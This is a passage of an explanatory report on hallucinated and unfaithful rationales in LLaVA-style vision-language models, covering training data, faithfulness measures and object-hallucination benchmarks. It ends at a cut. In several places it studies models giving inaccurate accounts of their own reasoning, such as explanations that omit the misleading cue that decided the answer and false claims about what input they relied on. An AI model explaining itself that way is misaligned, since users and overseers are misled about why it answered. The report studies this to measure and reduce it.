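# Hallucinated rationales in LLaVA-style vision-language models

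## How LLaVA-style models read an image and write a rationale

LLaVA-style models are vision-language models that take input in two modalities, images and text, and reply in words. They are named after LLaVA, the Large Language and Vision Assistant, which Liu, Li and colleagues introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). A small network connects an existing image encoder, which turns a picture into numbers, to an existing large language model, which predicts text.

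People often want a LLaVA-style model to give reasons as well as answers, such as why a picture is funny or why a post breaks a website's rules. A rationale is the text the model gives as the reason for its answer. Rationales from these models tend to read well, but some are hallucinated, meaning that they contain statements that neither the image nor the accompanying text supports. This happens partly because of how the models process images and partly because of the text they learned to imitate.

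Liu and colleagues used a photograph from OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 that shows a man ironing clothes at the back of a yellow taxi in a city street. A user might supply it with the caption "Man ironing clothes on the back of a taxi" and ask what is unusual about the scene. Captions in training data usually describe the picture, but those in newspapers or social media posts may serve another purpose. Working from the photograph alone, GPT-4 mentioned only an ironing board on a moving taxi. LLaVA described the man as holding a portable ladder, and also mentioned a traffic light, a fire hydrant and two other people.

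### From pixels to tokens

The image encoder first cuts the photograph into small square patches. The original LLaVA used a version of CLIP, which OpenAI had trained to match images with their captions. This version uses patches 14 pixels wide, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 16 × 16 = 256 patches. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the successor, LLaVA-1.5, which takes images of 336 by 336 pixels and therefore has 24 × 24 = 576 patches. For each patch, the encoder produces a vector, a long list of numbers that reflects the patch and some of its surroundings but doesn't include a label such as "iron" or "taxi".

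These vectors cannot go directly into the language model, which represents each token (a piece of text, often a word or part of a word) as a vector of a fixed length. In the original LLaVA, the connecting network was a single matrix W, which multiplies the encoder's output Z to give H = W · Z, a set of vectors with the same length as the language model's word vectors. Each of these is a visual token. *From Pixels to Prompts*, a 2026 account of vision-language models, describes them as additional prefix tokens, since they go in front of the words. The language model (in LLaVA's case Vicuna, a conversational version of Meta's LLaMA) receives one sequence, with the visual tokens for the photograph followed by the text tokens for the caption and the question.

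Inside the language model, each text position can draw on the visual tokens through attention. Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, traced where this matters by disabling parts of the process layer by layer. When they removed the image features from the first six layers, the models they tested kept more than 90% of their average performance. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, which has 32 layers, cutting the image out around layer 8 hurt performance most. They interpret this to mean that visual information joins the text in the middle layers, where a language model already represents meanings more than word pieces, and that after this point it matters less whether an idea came from the image or the text. This is useful for answering questions, but it makes it harder to tell whether a stated reason came from the picture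 or the caption.

### One token at a time

The model writes its reply step by step. At step t it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary:

p(yₜ | image, text, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the next token, the bar means "given", and y₁ to yₜ₋₁ are the tokens already written. The software picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the reply and repeats the step. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole reply.

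Each of these terms is conditioned on the image, which Liu and colleagues included explicitly to emphasise that all the answers are based on it. But including the image in the formula doesn't guarantee that it affects the probabilities. If the model gave "board" the same high probability after "ironing" whatever the picture showed, the formula would still hold exactly. Training raises the probability of the tokens in a reference answer, and where the preceding words already predict the next token well, the image can improve the prediction only slightly. The formula also has no term that compares a finished sentence with the image.

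The image's contribution varies a great deal in practice. In *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, Sun, Atarashi and colleagues (2025) had LLaVA-1.5 describe a picture, then fed the same words through the model without the picture and compared the probabilities at each token. Many probabilities hardly changed. Tokens at the start of a sentence depended more on the image than tokens later in the sentence. The comparison used a single picture, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how often this happens.

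Palacios and colleagues ran a broader set of benchmarks with and without the image. The smaller LLaVA-1.5 scored 76.6% on VQAv2, a set of everyday questions about photographs, and 42.4% without the photographs. On the multiple-choice science questions of ScienceQA, it scored 67.8% with images and 64.3% without. Its captioning scores fell to almost zero without the image, because the model had nothing else to go on. A narrow gap can mean that the questions did not need the picture, as Liu and colleagues had already noticed about some ScienceQA questions. The gap also varies between models of this design. The 8-billion-parameter version of the later LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 scored 98.8% on ScienceQA with images and 73.3% without. Still, a correct answer about an image is weak evidence that the model used the image to produce it. The answer may instead come from the language prior, which is what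 the language model would predict from its text training before taking the image into account.

### Training on descriptions by a writer without the picture

Liu and colleagues trained the original LLaVA in two stages. The first used 595,000 image-caption pairs filtered from a larger web collection. Each sample paired an image with a request for a brief description, and the original caption served as the correct answer. They trained only the connecting matrix W, keeping the encoder and the language model frozen, to bring the visual tokens into a form that the language model could already use.

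The second stage trained both W and the language model and kept the encoder frozen. It used 158,000 instructions with answers: 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 examples of "complex reasoning", which come closest to rationales. This stage gave LLaVA its ability to explain. On a small test of 90 questions about 30 images, its complex reasoning score, measured against reference answers from GPT-4, rose from 18.5% without the second stage to 96.5% with it.

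GPT-4 wrote the second-stage data, in a version that accepted only text. For each photograph it received several human-written captions and a list of boxes, each consisting of an object's name and the coordinates of a rectangle around it. It never received the photograph. The prompt for the conversations nevertheless instructed GPT-4 to answer as though it were looking at the image. The prompt did contain safeguards: it asked for questions with definite answers and ruled out uncertain details. For the harder questions it also requested examples or reasoning steps "to make the content more convincing and well-organized". So from the start, being convincing was an explicit aim of the text from which LLaVA learned to give reasons. (The judge in the 90-question test was a text-only GPT-4 as well, reading descriptions in place of the pictures.)

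A sample that Liu and colleagues print shows how a description written from captions and boxes can go wrong. The captions describe people loading luggage into an SUV in an underground garage, and the boxes list three people, two backpacks, two suitcases, a bicycle and four cars including the SUV. The description places one of the other cars behind the SUV and slightly to its left, but the coordinates put all three other cars at or beyond the SUV's right-hand edge. The description also has a backpack lying near the left rear wheel, although no caption or box mentions a wheel. The smallest car's box covers about 3% of the picture's width and 5% of its height. If the whole photograph is 224 pixels square, the box is roughly 7 by 10 pixels, smaller than one patch.

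Training on text like this makes a model more likely to name a car it can barely resolve and to state an object's position incorrectly. The model could learn to supply as much detail as a good description usually has, whether or not the visual tokens carry that detail. Liu and colleagues came to a similar view in their LLaVA-1.5 paper. Hallucination dropped significantly when they raised the input resolution to 448 by 448 pixels, without correcting the training text. They plausibly inferred from this that a model can tolerate a few errors in its data but learns to hallucinate when enough of the text describes things too fine for its input resolution. The 2023 paper *To See is to Believe* also argued that deriving instructions from textual descriptions limits fine-grained visual understanding. Its remedy was a new dataset generated by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images.

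LLaVA's training text contained some rationales supported by the evidence and others that went beyond it, all written in the same assured style. One supported rationale appears in an example that GPT-4 was given as a model to follow. The answer says that the photo cannot settle whether a skier is skiing cross-country or downhill, then leans towards cross-country, citing a trail sign and the foothills, which are both in the captions.

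### What later versions changed

LLaVA-1.5 replaced the single matrix with a two-layer network, raised the image resolution and enlarged the second-stage data to 665,000 samples. Most of the added samples call for a single word, an option letter, a one-sentence caption or box coordinates. The long answers come from the original 158,000 samples and from 40,000 text-only conversations between people and ChatGPT. LLaVA-1.5 therefore learned to write long explanations from answers that were written without access to an image.

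LLaVA-NeXT then quadrupled the input resolution and improved the mixture of training data, according to *MLLM-Microscope*, a 2026 study of such models. With LLaVA-OneVision, Li et al. extended the approach to multiple images and video. The next release, *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025), adopted a new encoder and the language model Qwen3, and was trained on much more data, with 85 million image–text pairs followed by 22 million instruction samples. The newest, *LLaVA-OneVision-2*, appeared in May 2026. It has another new encoder and four training stages, and it handles long videos by concentrating its visual tokens on the parts that change most. Its connector is still a two-layer network, and its language model is still trained to predict the next token. Better encoders and more data give the language model more information about the image, but the generation formula allows the model to ignore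 the image as much as before.

### Reasons before the answer, after it, or marked in the input

When asked to say whether the ironing photograph was unusual and explain in detail, LLaVA-1.5 began its reply with "Yes". It then said that people usually iron indoors, that standing on a moving vehicle is dangerous, and that a suitcase and a handbag in the scene suggest the man is travelling. "Yes" was already among the tokens y₁ to yₜ₋₁ when the first reason appeared, so this written rationale cannot have produced the answer and can only justify it after the fact. A reader has to check the photograph to know whether the bags are really there, because the sentence would be just as fluent if they weren't.

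A rationale written before the answer can affect it, because the model generates the answer conditioned on the rationale's tokens. LLaVA worked in this order on a ScienceQA item about whether a rocking chair was wood or silk. It wrote that the legs were wood and the back and seat were silk, then chose silk. The correct choice was wood. The text-only GPT-4 answered correctly, reasoning sensibly, but without using the picture, that rocking chairs usually need sturdy materials. Even when the rationale comes first, it may not affect the answer, because the model can also use the image and question directly. Liu and colleagues compared the two orders on ScienceQA. Training with the rationale first reached 89.77% accuracy after six passes through the data, while training with the answer first took twelve to reach the same figure. They concluded that putting the rationale first speeds up training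 considerably but adds relatively little to final performance.

The third kind is an extracted rationale, which only marks parts of the input. For the ironing photograph, it might highlight "ironing" and "taxi" in the caption and draw a rectangle around the board. It cannot invent a suitcase, but it can mark something that played no part in the answer, and the reader has to work out why the marked part matters. A LLaVA-style model can imitate this format, since the training data of LLaVA-1.5 include requests for the coordinates of a region that matches a description. However, the model generates those coordinates as text, so the rectangle may land on the wrong object. A rationale of any kind is grounded if the input supports it, and faithful if it reflects what determined the answer.

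### Where people use them

LLaVA-style models are most commonly used to answer questions about pictures. Liu and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 on VizWiz, a set of 8,000 images with questions from visually impaired people, who may be unable to check a stated reason against the photograph.

Memes are harder, because the joke or the insult usually lies in the combination of picture and words. One of LLaVA's first published demonstrations used a meme of chicken nuggets arranged roughly like a world map on a tray, under a sentence about how beautiful the Earth looks from space. LLaVA explained the joke well enough, but then quoted a punchline that it said was in smaller text at the bottom, and that punchline is absent from the meme's wording as the paper prints it. A content moderator deciding whether to remove a post may read the rationale more closely than the post, and could remove the post because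 of an invented quotation.

News images raise another difficulty because it is seldom possible to tell from the pixels alone who is in a picture, where it was taken or why the people in it are acting as they are. That information often comes from the caption or from outside knowledge. If the ironing photograph ran in a newspaper, a rationale might call the scene a publicity stunt, a protest or an extreme sport. Each would be a fluent explanation of why the scene is unusual, but there isn't enough information in the photograph to choose between them.

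## Plausible, grounded and faithful rationales

A rationale is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, whether or not it is grounded or faithful. Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg distinguished plausibility from faithfulness in 2020. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) summarises them as arguing that only faithfulness can be evaluated without human judgement. Researchers check plausibility by asking readers or by comparing the rationale with an explanation that a person wrote. They check grounding by comparing the rationale with the image and text. Faithfulness is the hardest to establish because it requires experiments on the model.

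The usual check on plausibility scores a rationale by its closeness to one human explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that this ignores other explanations that may be valid, and that a doctor and a layperson may be convinced by different things.

### Where the three come apart

A model can answer correctly but invent its reason. *RAPPER* (Chang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a photograph with a clear blue sky. Asked about the weather, a model correctly answers "sunny" but explains that the sun is big, although the sun is not in the picture. Someone who couldn't see the photograph would probably accept this rationale, but it is ungrounded and therefore hallucinated.

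A rationale can describe an image accurately even if the details it mentions did not affect the model's answer. Suppose a model says "yes" whenever it is asked whether a photograph is unusual, because people rarely ask that about ordinary ones. Asked about the ironing photograph, it says "yes" and explains that a man is ironing on the back of a taxi. This rationale is plausible and grounded, so it is not hallucinated, but it is unfaithful because the ironing made no difference to the answer. A reader who checked it against the photograph would find no error, and would notice the problem only by asking the model the same question about other photographs.

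A rationale can also be faithful and give a bad reason. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, asked models for the colour of a polygon in a drawing, then added a cue pointing to a wrong answer, either a set of marks on the image or a written hint. If a model calls a purple polygon red and explains that the hint gave red as the answer, the explanation is grounded, because the hint is in the text. It may well be faithful too, but the hint is a poor reason for calling the polygon red.

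In practice, it is hard to know whether such an admission is complete, so an admitted shortcut needs testing as much as any other rationale. Rahimiakbar and colleagues took 50 drawings that the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B had read correctly without cues. When they added misleading marks to the images, the model chose the wrong answer the marks indicated for 44 drawings, and only 4 of its explanations for those answers mentioned the marks. Adding a misleading hint as well raised the number of wrong answers to 49, but also raised the number of explanations that mentioned at least one cue to 43. However, 35 of the 49 explanations mentioned only the hint, although the marks alone had misled the model on most of the same drawings. The hint may have replaced the marks as the cause of these errors, or the marks may still have had an effect that the explanations left out.

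A model may also write that it relied on the image, or that it had all the information it needed. The image and text can neither support nor contradict such a claim about the model, so it does not meet the definition of a hallucinated rationale even when it is false. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) compared such claims by ten vision-language models with the models' behaviour when the missing image or text was restored. The models underestimated the effect of restoring it in 78 of 80 combinations of model, task and condition.

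Authors use these words differently. Chang and colleagues call a rationale implausible when it is irrelevant to the question, as in "sunny, because there is a tower", and faithful when it matches the image. In this report's terms, the tower rationale is implausible but grounded, provided there is a tower, and we can't tell from the example whether it is faithful. Papers also differ on "counterfactual". Some use it for a rationale that contradicts the facts, and others for a test in which the researcher changes the input to see what happens.

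### Deleting the evidence

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of text datasets in which people had marked the supporting evidence, proposed two scores for faithfulness. Both start from m(x), the probability that the model gives to its own answer when it sees the full input x. If r is the part of the input that the rationale marks, then:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

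sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the evidence should make the model less sure. Despite its name, sufficiency should be low, because the model should be about as sure with the evidence alone as with the full input. Other versions of the scores use accuracy or another performance measure instead of the probability.

The caption "Man ironing clothes on the back of a taxi" can illustrate comprehensiveness and sufficiency with some invented figures. The model classes the scene as unusual with a probability of 0.90, and its rationale marks "ironing" and "taxi". The probability drops to 0.35 without those two words and is 0.84 with only them. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.84 = 0.06, so the rationale does well on both. A rationale marking "man" and "clothes" might give 0.87 without the words and 0.40 with only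 them. Its scores would be 0.03 and 0.50, which suggests that those words had little to do with the answer.

DeYoung and colleagues found that plausibility and faithfulness can also differ when measured in this way. They used attention weights and LIME to rank the words in film reviews by their importance to the same classifier. LIME changes the input repeatedly and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. The attention ranking agreed better with the words that people had marked, scoring 0.417 against 0.280 for LIME. But removing the words that LIME ranked highest affected the classifier more, giving a comprehensiveness of 0.187 against 0.129 for attention, averaged over deletions of different sizes.

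*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a procedure that inflates these scores without changing how well the model does its task. On a dataset of medical trial reports, it raised the comprehensiveness of randomly ranked words from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's task score stayed at 58.2. LLaVA-style models add a further difficulty because the same evidence often appears in both the image and the text. If the photograph shows the taxi, deleting "taxi" from the caption may barely change the probability, even though the model normally uses that word. A fair test would have to remove the taxi from both the photograph and the caption.

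Free text presents a more basic problem because it isn't part of the input, so there is nothing to delete. LLaVA-1.5's explanation of the ironing photograph, that people usually iron indoors, relied on general knowledge that corresponds to no patch or word. If the model had invented the suitcase it mentioned, the image would contain no suitcase to remove. A researcher could try to match each statement to a region of the image, but the result would then depend on the researcher's matching as well as on the model. DeYoung and colleagues avoided the issue by using only the highlighted words from a dataset that also included written explanations. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) similarly notes that plausibility scores based on human highlights may not suit free text that has no single correct version.

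### Removing an object from the photograph

It is still possible to change the input and see whether a written explanation keeps up. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) does this by having an image editor remove one object, such as a backpack, and fill in the background. The model answers and explains both versions of the photograph. The test records how far the answer probabilities moved:

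shift = ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + …)

The p's are the probabilities of the answers before the edit, and the q's are the probabilities after it. If three answers go from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the shift is 0.3. The test also records whether either explanation mentioned the backpack. Over thousands of photographs, a faithful model should mention an object more often when removing it causes a large shift. The final score is the correlation between the size of the shift and whether the object was mentioned, with 0 meaning no relationship.

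Eight open models scored poorly. On A-OKVQA, a set of questions requiring everyday knowledge, the average correlation was 0.303 when the explanation followed the answer and 0.200 when it came first. On SNLI-VE, where the model judges whether a sentence follows from a photograph, the figures were 0.264 and 0.129. Explanations sometimes left out a very important object and mentioned one that hardly mattered. The test may account for some of the weakness, since about 12% of 141 manually checked cases had a faulty edit or description.

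Explanations written after the answer cannot have produced it, but they did better on the test, which only measures whether an explanation names the objects that affect the answer. Once the model has an answer, it can pick out objects that fit it. When it writes the explanation first, it has no chosen answer to work from, and the test doesn't measure whether the steps in that explanation influenced the answer that followed.

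A simpler version of the test counts a failure only when the top answer changes and the explanation omits the object. Nearly every model scored above 0.89 on it, because removing one small object seldom changes the top answer. A high faithfulness score can therefore mean that few of the test cases could have revealed an unfaithful explanation.

### How much comes from the image and how much from the text

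Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, estimated how much each part of the input contributes to the words a model writes. Their measure, MM-SHAP, works for free-text rationales because it doesn't require them to mark any part of the input. It uses Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a total fairly among contributors, to divide the probability of the next output token among the text tokens and image patches. MM-SHAP hides different combinations of tokens and patches, then averages how much the probability changes when each one is added back.

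With just two players, the text and the image, Shapley values are easy to calculate by hand. Suppose the probability of "yes" is 0.1 with neither, 0.7 with the text alone, 0.2 with the image alone and 0.9 with both. The text adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.7 if it comes after the image, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.65. The image adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes after the text, so its value is 0.15. The text's share is then 0.65 / (0.65 + 0.15), or about 81%.

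For a real reply, MM-SHAP repeats this for every output token, rescales the values so that they are comparable, and averages them for each input token. It then ignores plus and minus signs and adds up the text tokens (Φ_T) and the image patches (Φ_I):

text share = Φ_T / (Φ_T + Φ_I)

The image share is the remainder. Dropping the signs means a patch that made the chosen word less likely still counts as used. The number of combinations doubles with each token, so Parcalabescu and Frank sampled a small fraction of them and cut the image into fewer, larger patches, usually 36. Even so, checking self-consistency with Shapley values took about 25 minutes per example on the LLaVA-NeXT models.

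The second measure, CC-SHAP, tests whether the model used the same input for its explanation as for its answer. It calculates each input token's contribution to the answer and to the explanation, this time keeping the signs, and takes the cosine similarity of the two lists. A score of 1 means the contributions were in the same proportions, 0 means they were unrelated, and −1 means they were opposite. If the word "taxi" contributed most to the answer, but the patches showing a traffic light contributed most to the explanation, the score would be low.

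Parcalabescu and Frank tested three LLaVA-type models with 7 billion parameters. BakLLaVA has the LLaVA-1.5 design with a different language model, and the other two are versions of LLaVA-NeXT. They added mPLUG-Owl3, a newer model from another family that had also trained on video. These are the results for 100 everyday questions about photographs, with the explanation written after the answer:

| Model | Text share in answer | Text share in explanation | CC-SHAP |
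|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 87% | 63% | 0.22 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 97% | 69% | −0.07 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 89% | 84% | 0.12 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 85% | 83% | 0.43 |

The text contributed most to both answers and explanations, but the image had a larger share in the explanations than in the answers. On VALSE, a benchmark where the models chose between a true caption and a slightly altered one, the three LLaVA-type models had average CC-SHAP scores between −0.04 and −0.06, compared with 0.12 for mPLUG-Owl3. Parcalabescu and Frank ask why a model would rely little on the image to answer but more on it to explain the answer. One likely reason is that explanations of pictures usually describe them, so the model needs the image to write something that reads like an explanation. This would produce rationales like the one in the ironing example, which describe the photograph accurately but cite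 details that had little influence on the answer.

A text share of 89% doesn't mean that the image was almost useless, because the text includes the question, and hiding the question ruins nearly any answer. Palacios and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 does much worse on similar questions without the photographs. A high image share doesn't show that a rationale is grounded either, since a patch can contribute strongly to a word that misdescribes it. Parcalabescu and Frank are careful to call CC-SHAP a measure of self-consistency rather than faithfulness. A model could draw on the same tokens twice and process them differently each time.

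They also ran several older tests, some of which change the rationale and check whether the answer changes. On open-ended questions, the results were implausibly uniform: all three LLaVA-type models looked 100% faithful when the reasoning was cut short and 0% faithful when it was paraphrased. The tests treat a change in the answer as meaningful, but a free-form answer can change its wording without changing its meaning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating faithfulness tests as an open problem, with conclusions that can vary between tasks and models.

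Heavy reliance on text extends beyond these older models. *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) examined 20 models with a measure that separates what the image and the text each supply alone from what only their combination supplies. On three benchmarks, including the university-level questions of MMMU, removing the image lowered accuracy by less than 3.5 percentage points. The combination mattered much more on other benchmarks, so how much a model relies on text also depends on the questions.

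### An early count of hallucinated rationales

In *Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a text-only model of about 200 million parameters on science questions from ScienceQA. It answered 81.63% correctly when it gave only the answer, but 69.32% when it wrote a rationale first. To find out why, they split the work between two models, one to write the rationale and one to read it and answer. This pair answered 78.57% correctly. In a random sample of 50 of the pair's errors, they found hallucinated rationales in 28 (56%).

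A rationale can be both hallucinated and faithful. In one example, a picture shows two magnets with a north pole facing a south pole, and the question asks whether they will attract or repel. The model, which had no access to the picture, wrote that two south poles were facing each other, that like poles repel, and that the magnets would therefore repel. This is close to a mirage, a confident description of an image that nobody supplied. Unlike in the sunny-weather example, the invented statement probably determined the answer, because the second model read it before answering and the conclusion follows from it.

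Zhang and colleagues also scored the rationales by their overlap with the reference explanations, and the text-only model got 90.73 out of 100. Most of these explanations follow a fixed pattern, so naming the wrong pole changes only a few words. A rationale can therefore score very high for resembling a human explanation even when its decisive fact is wrong.

Adding an automatic caption of the image to the text raised the pair's accuracy only slightly, to 79.37%. Adding features from an image encoder raised it to 85.31% and corrected 17 of the 28 hallucination errors (60.7%). Most of the remaining errors involved reading maps. This is good evidence that many of the rationales were wrong because the model had no access to the image. But the 56% is a share of the errors in a small sample from a model without image input, so it can't be used to estimate how often LLaVA-style models hallucinate.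 Those models have image features from the start and still produce rationales like those in the next experiment.

### Training on better rationales

*Towards Rationale-Answer Alignment of LVLMs via Self-Rationale Calibration* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that if models hallucinate reasons because they have seen too few good ones, training on better rationales should fix the problem. Wu, Yan and colleagues observed that LLaVA-1.5 often answered correctly while giving reasons that contradicted the picture or did not support the answer. They attributed this to training data made up largely of short answers.

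Wu and colleagues first gave a large vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-72B, questions with their correct answers and had it work backwards to a rationale for each. A text-only model discarded the poor rationales, and the researchers trained LLaVA-1.5 on about 20,000 of the rest to give a reason before every answer. The retrained model then wrote up to six responses to each of a further set of questions. A small scoring model compared these responses in pairs, using the correct answer and some factual checks. Finally, the researchers trained LLaVA-1.5 to prefer the best response to the worst, and repeated the cycle.

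On MMStar, a broad test of visual questions, LLaVA-1.5's score rose from 32.1 to 38.9, and the larger LLaVA-NeXT's rose from 42.6 to 47.6. On HallusionBench, which tests for hallucinations and visual illusions, LLaVA-1.5 rose from 24.7 to 27.3 and LLaVA-NeXT from 32.1 to 37.5. Learning to write rationales accounts for only a small part of the MMStar gain by itself. LLaVA-1.5 scored 34.7 after that step, compared with 33.7 after training on the same data without rationales. Most of the improvement came from the later rounds of comparing responses, but these helped much less if the model had skipped the rationale step.

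These are real improvements in answers, but they are weaker evidence about the reasons. The filter for the training rationales checked that each one supported the answer, was logically coherent and agreed with general knowledge, but not that it matched the image. The later factual checks do concern visual details, but LLaVA-1.5 itself answers the questions about the image, so it can confirm its own mistakes. A rationale worked back from a known answer is also a justification, wherever it appears in the reply. Wu and colleagues did not test whether the new rationales were faithful, for example by removing the evidence they cite.

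*Critique Before Thinking* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts the rationale in the question instead. In its method, Re-Critic, GPT-4o receives an image, a question and the correct answer, and explains the main reasons for that answer. For a question about the colour of a shiny object, it might explain how reflective surfaces behave. LLaVA-1.5 then learns to answer the question with this explanation included. Yang and colleagues added such rationales to 10,000 of LLaVA-1.5's 665,000 training samples. Afterwards the model judged pairs of its own responses and was trained to prefer the ones it had judged better.

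The effect on hallucination was modest. On POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if particular objects are in a picture, LLaVA-1.5's score rose from 85.9 to 86.5. On Object HalBench, which measures hallucinated objects in detailed descriptions, the share of responses with a hallucination fell from 56.4% to 49.6%. The inserted rationales alone reduced it to 53.5%, and the self-judging alone left it nearly unchanged at 56.7%, so combining them worked better than using either alone. The existing method HA-DPO, which trains on preferred and rejected responses without adding rationales, reduced the share further, to 39.9%, but lowered the POPE score to 84.3.

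About half of the descriptions still contained an object that was not in the picture. POPE and Object HalBench measure descriptions and short answers. Re-Critic teaches a model to read rationales more than to write them, and its gains on these tests could occur without any change in how faithful the model's explanations are.

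## Co-occurrence bias

Co-occurrence bias means asserting one thing because it often appeared alongside another in the training data. The objects that LLaVA-style models invent usually suit the scene. For example, a model may write "sink" after mentioning a kitchen, or "keyboard" after mentioning an office (*HII-DPO*, 2026).

The bias takes two forms. One object can suggest another, as a kitchen suggests a sink, or a keyword in the caption can suggest a whole category or story. A model might call a meme hateful because it contains the word "slaves", regardless of the rest of the sentence, or explain the ironing photograph as a commuter running late because the caption mentions a taxi. Researchers have measured invented objects far more than invented categories or stories, because large collections of photographs come with lists of the objects in them. A program can check each object a model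 names against those lists, but nobody has a comparable list of the stories that a photograph fails to support.

### A worked example

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose 40% of training texts about ironing mention a washing machine, and a model explaining the ironing photograph starts from that figure as the probability that one is present. What the model can make out in the photograph then raises or lowers it:

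likelihood ratio = P(visual evidence | washing machine) / P(visual evidence | no washing machine)

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability that the washing machine is there divided by the probability that it isn't, so they start at 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.667. A likelihood ratio of 0.9 means the evidence barely counts against a washing machine, perhaps because much of the scene is blurred. The new odds are 0.667 × 0.9 = 0.6, a probability of 0.6 / 1.6 = 37.5%. With a clear view of the scene, the ratio might be 0.05, which would lower the odds to 0.033 and the probability to 3.2%.

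If the model had started from a base rate of 2%, the weak evidence would have left a probability of only 1.8%. A strong association therefore causes the most error when the model also gets little information from the image. The 40% base rate is also wrong for this photograph, because most texts about ironing describe homes and this man is on the back of a taxi.

A LLaVA-style model combines what it learned from text with what it gets from the image in its next-token probabilities, rather than doing this calculation as a separate step. If those probabilities matched the example, a model that samples its tokens from them would mention a washing machine in more than a third of its replies, and might show no doubt when it did.

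### Asking about absent objects

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du et al., 2023) introduced POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation). POPE consists of six questions, such as "Is there a chair in the image?", about each of 500 photographs from MSCOCO, a collection with labels for 80 kinds of object. Half of the questions about each photograph are about objects that are present, and the other half are about absent ones.

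POPE has three versions that differ only in the absent objects they use. The random version uses any of them, the popular version uses those most common in the whole collection, and the adversarial version uses those that most often appear with the objects in the photograph. For a photograph of a laid dining table, a question might be about a zebra in the random version, a car in the popular version and a wine glass in the adversarial version. A model with co-occurrence bias should do worst on the adversarial questions.

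The first LLaVA did badly on all three versions because it said "yes" to between 95% and 99% of the questions. Always saying "yes" would score 50%, so its results reveal a habit of agreeing and very little about co-occurrence. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models*, and Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, tested later versions, which give a clearer picture:

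| Model | Random | Popular | Adversarial | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 54.4% | 52.4% | 50.8% | Li and colleagues |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 89.0% | 85.0% | 78.8% | Tan and colleagues |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 91.9% | 89.1% | 85.5% | Neuhaus and Hein |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 90.2% | 88.6% | 87.4% | Neuhaus and Hein |

The gap between random and adversarial questions is 10.2 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5 and 2.8 for LLaVA-OneVision. Some of the MSCOCO labels behind these scores are wrong, so Neuhaus and Hein had two people relabel all 500 photographs and dropped the ambiguous cases. On the corrected questions about absent objects, LLaVA-OneVision wrongly answered "yes" to 2.6% of the random questions, 4.2% of the popular ones and 6.1% of the adversarial ones, compared with 5.9%, 9.1% and 14.9% for LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna. The bias is therefore weaker in the newer model but still present. Part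 of the effect comes from objects being common in general, since errors also rise from random to popular questions.

Raw co-occurrence counts favour objects that are common everywhere, such as people and chairs. Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, corrected for this in a benchmark called HalluScope by using pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

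If baseball bats appeared in 1% of photographs and baseball gloves in 2%, chance alone would put them together in 0.02%. If they appeared together in 0.8%, that would be 40 times the chance rate, so their pointwise mutual information (PMI) would be high. For each absent object, HalluScope adds up its PMI with everything in the photograph, and the object with the highest total is used in a question. The questions for one baseball scene cover a bat that is present, an unrelated statue that is absent, and a baseball cap that is absent but strongly associated with the scene.

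LLaVA-1.5 was correct on 94.8% of present objects and 91.1% of unrelated absent objects, but only 54.6% of associated absent objects. Qwen2-VL, a model of similar size from another family, was correct on 86.8% of associated absent objects, so the weakness varies considerably between models.

HalluScope also asks questions that assume the absent object is present, such as "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?" LLaVA-1.5 rejected the false assumption in only 6.3% of cases. Khayatan and colleagues conclude that the wording of a question can matter even more than learned associations. These questions still name a strongly associated object, so the 6.3% reflects both the wording and the association. A request for a rationale can make the same false assumption if it asks why an absent object is there.

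### Invented objects in descriptions

Li and colleagues also looked at descriptions, because a model writing a rationale has to name objects itself, while a yes-or-no question gives it the name. In photographs with a dining table, about 56% of the objects that the first LLaVA hallucinated were among the ten that most often appear with dining tables in MSCOCO. If the hallucinated objects had been spread evenly over the other 79 kinds of object, the figure would have been about 13%. However, across all the photographs, 46% of hallucinated objects were among the ten most common in the collection. Some of those also often appear with dining tables, so general frequency could explain much of the 56%.

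Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, proposed a co-occurrence score for a whole description. It was part of their work on LURE, a model that corrects other models' descriptions. For each invented object i and every other object j in the description, they calculate

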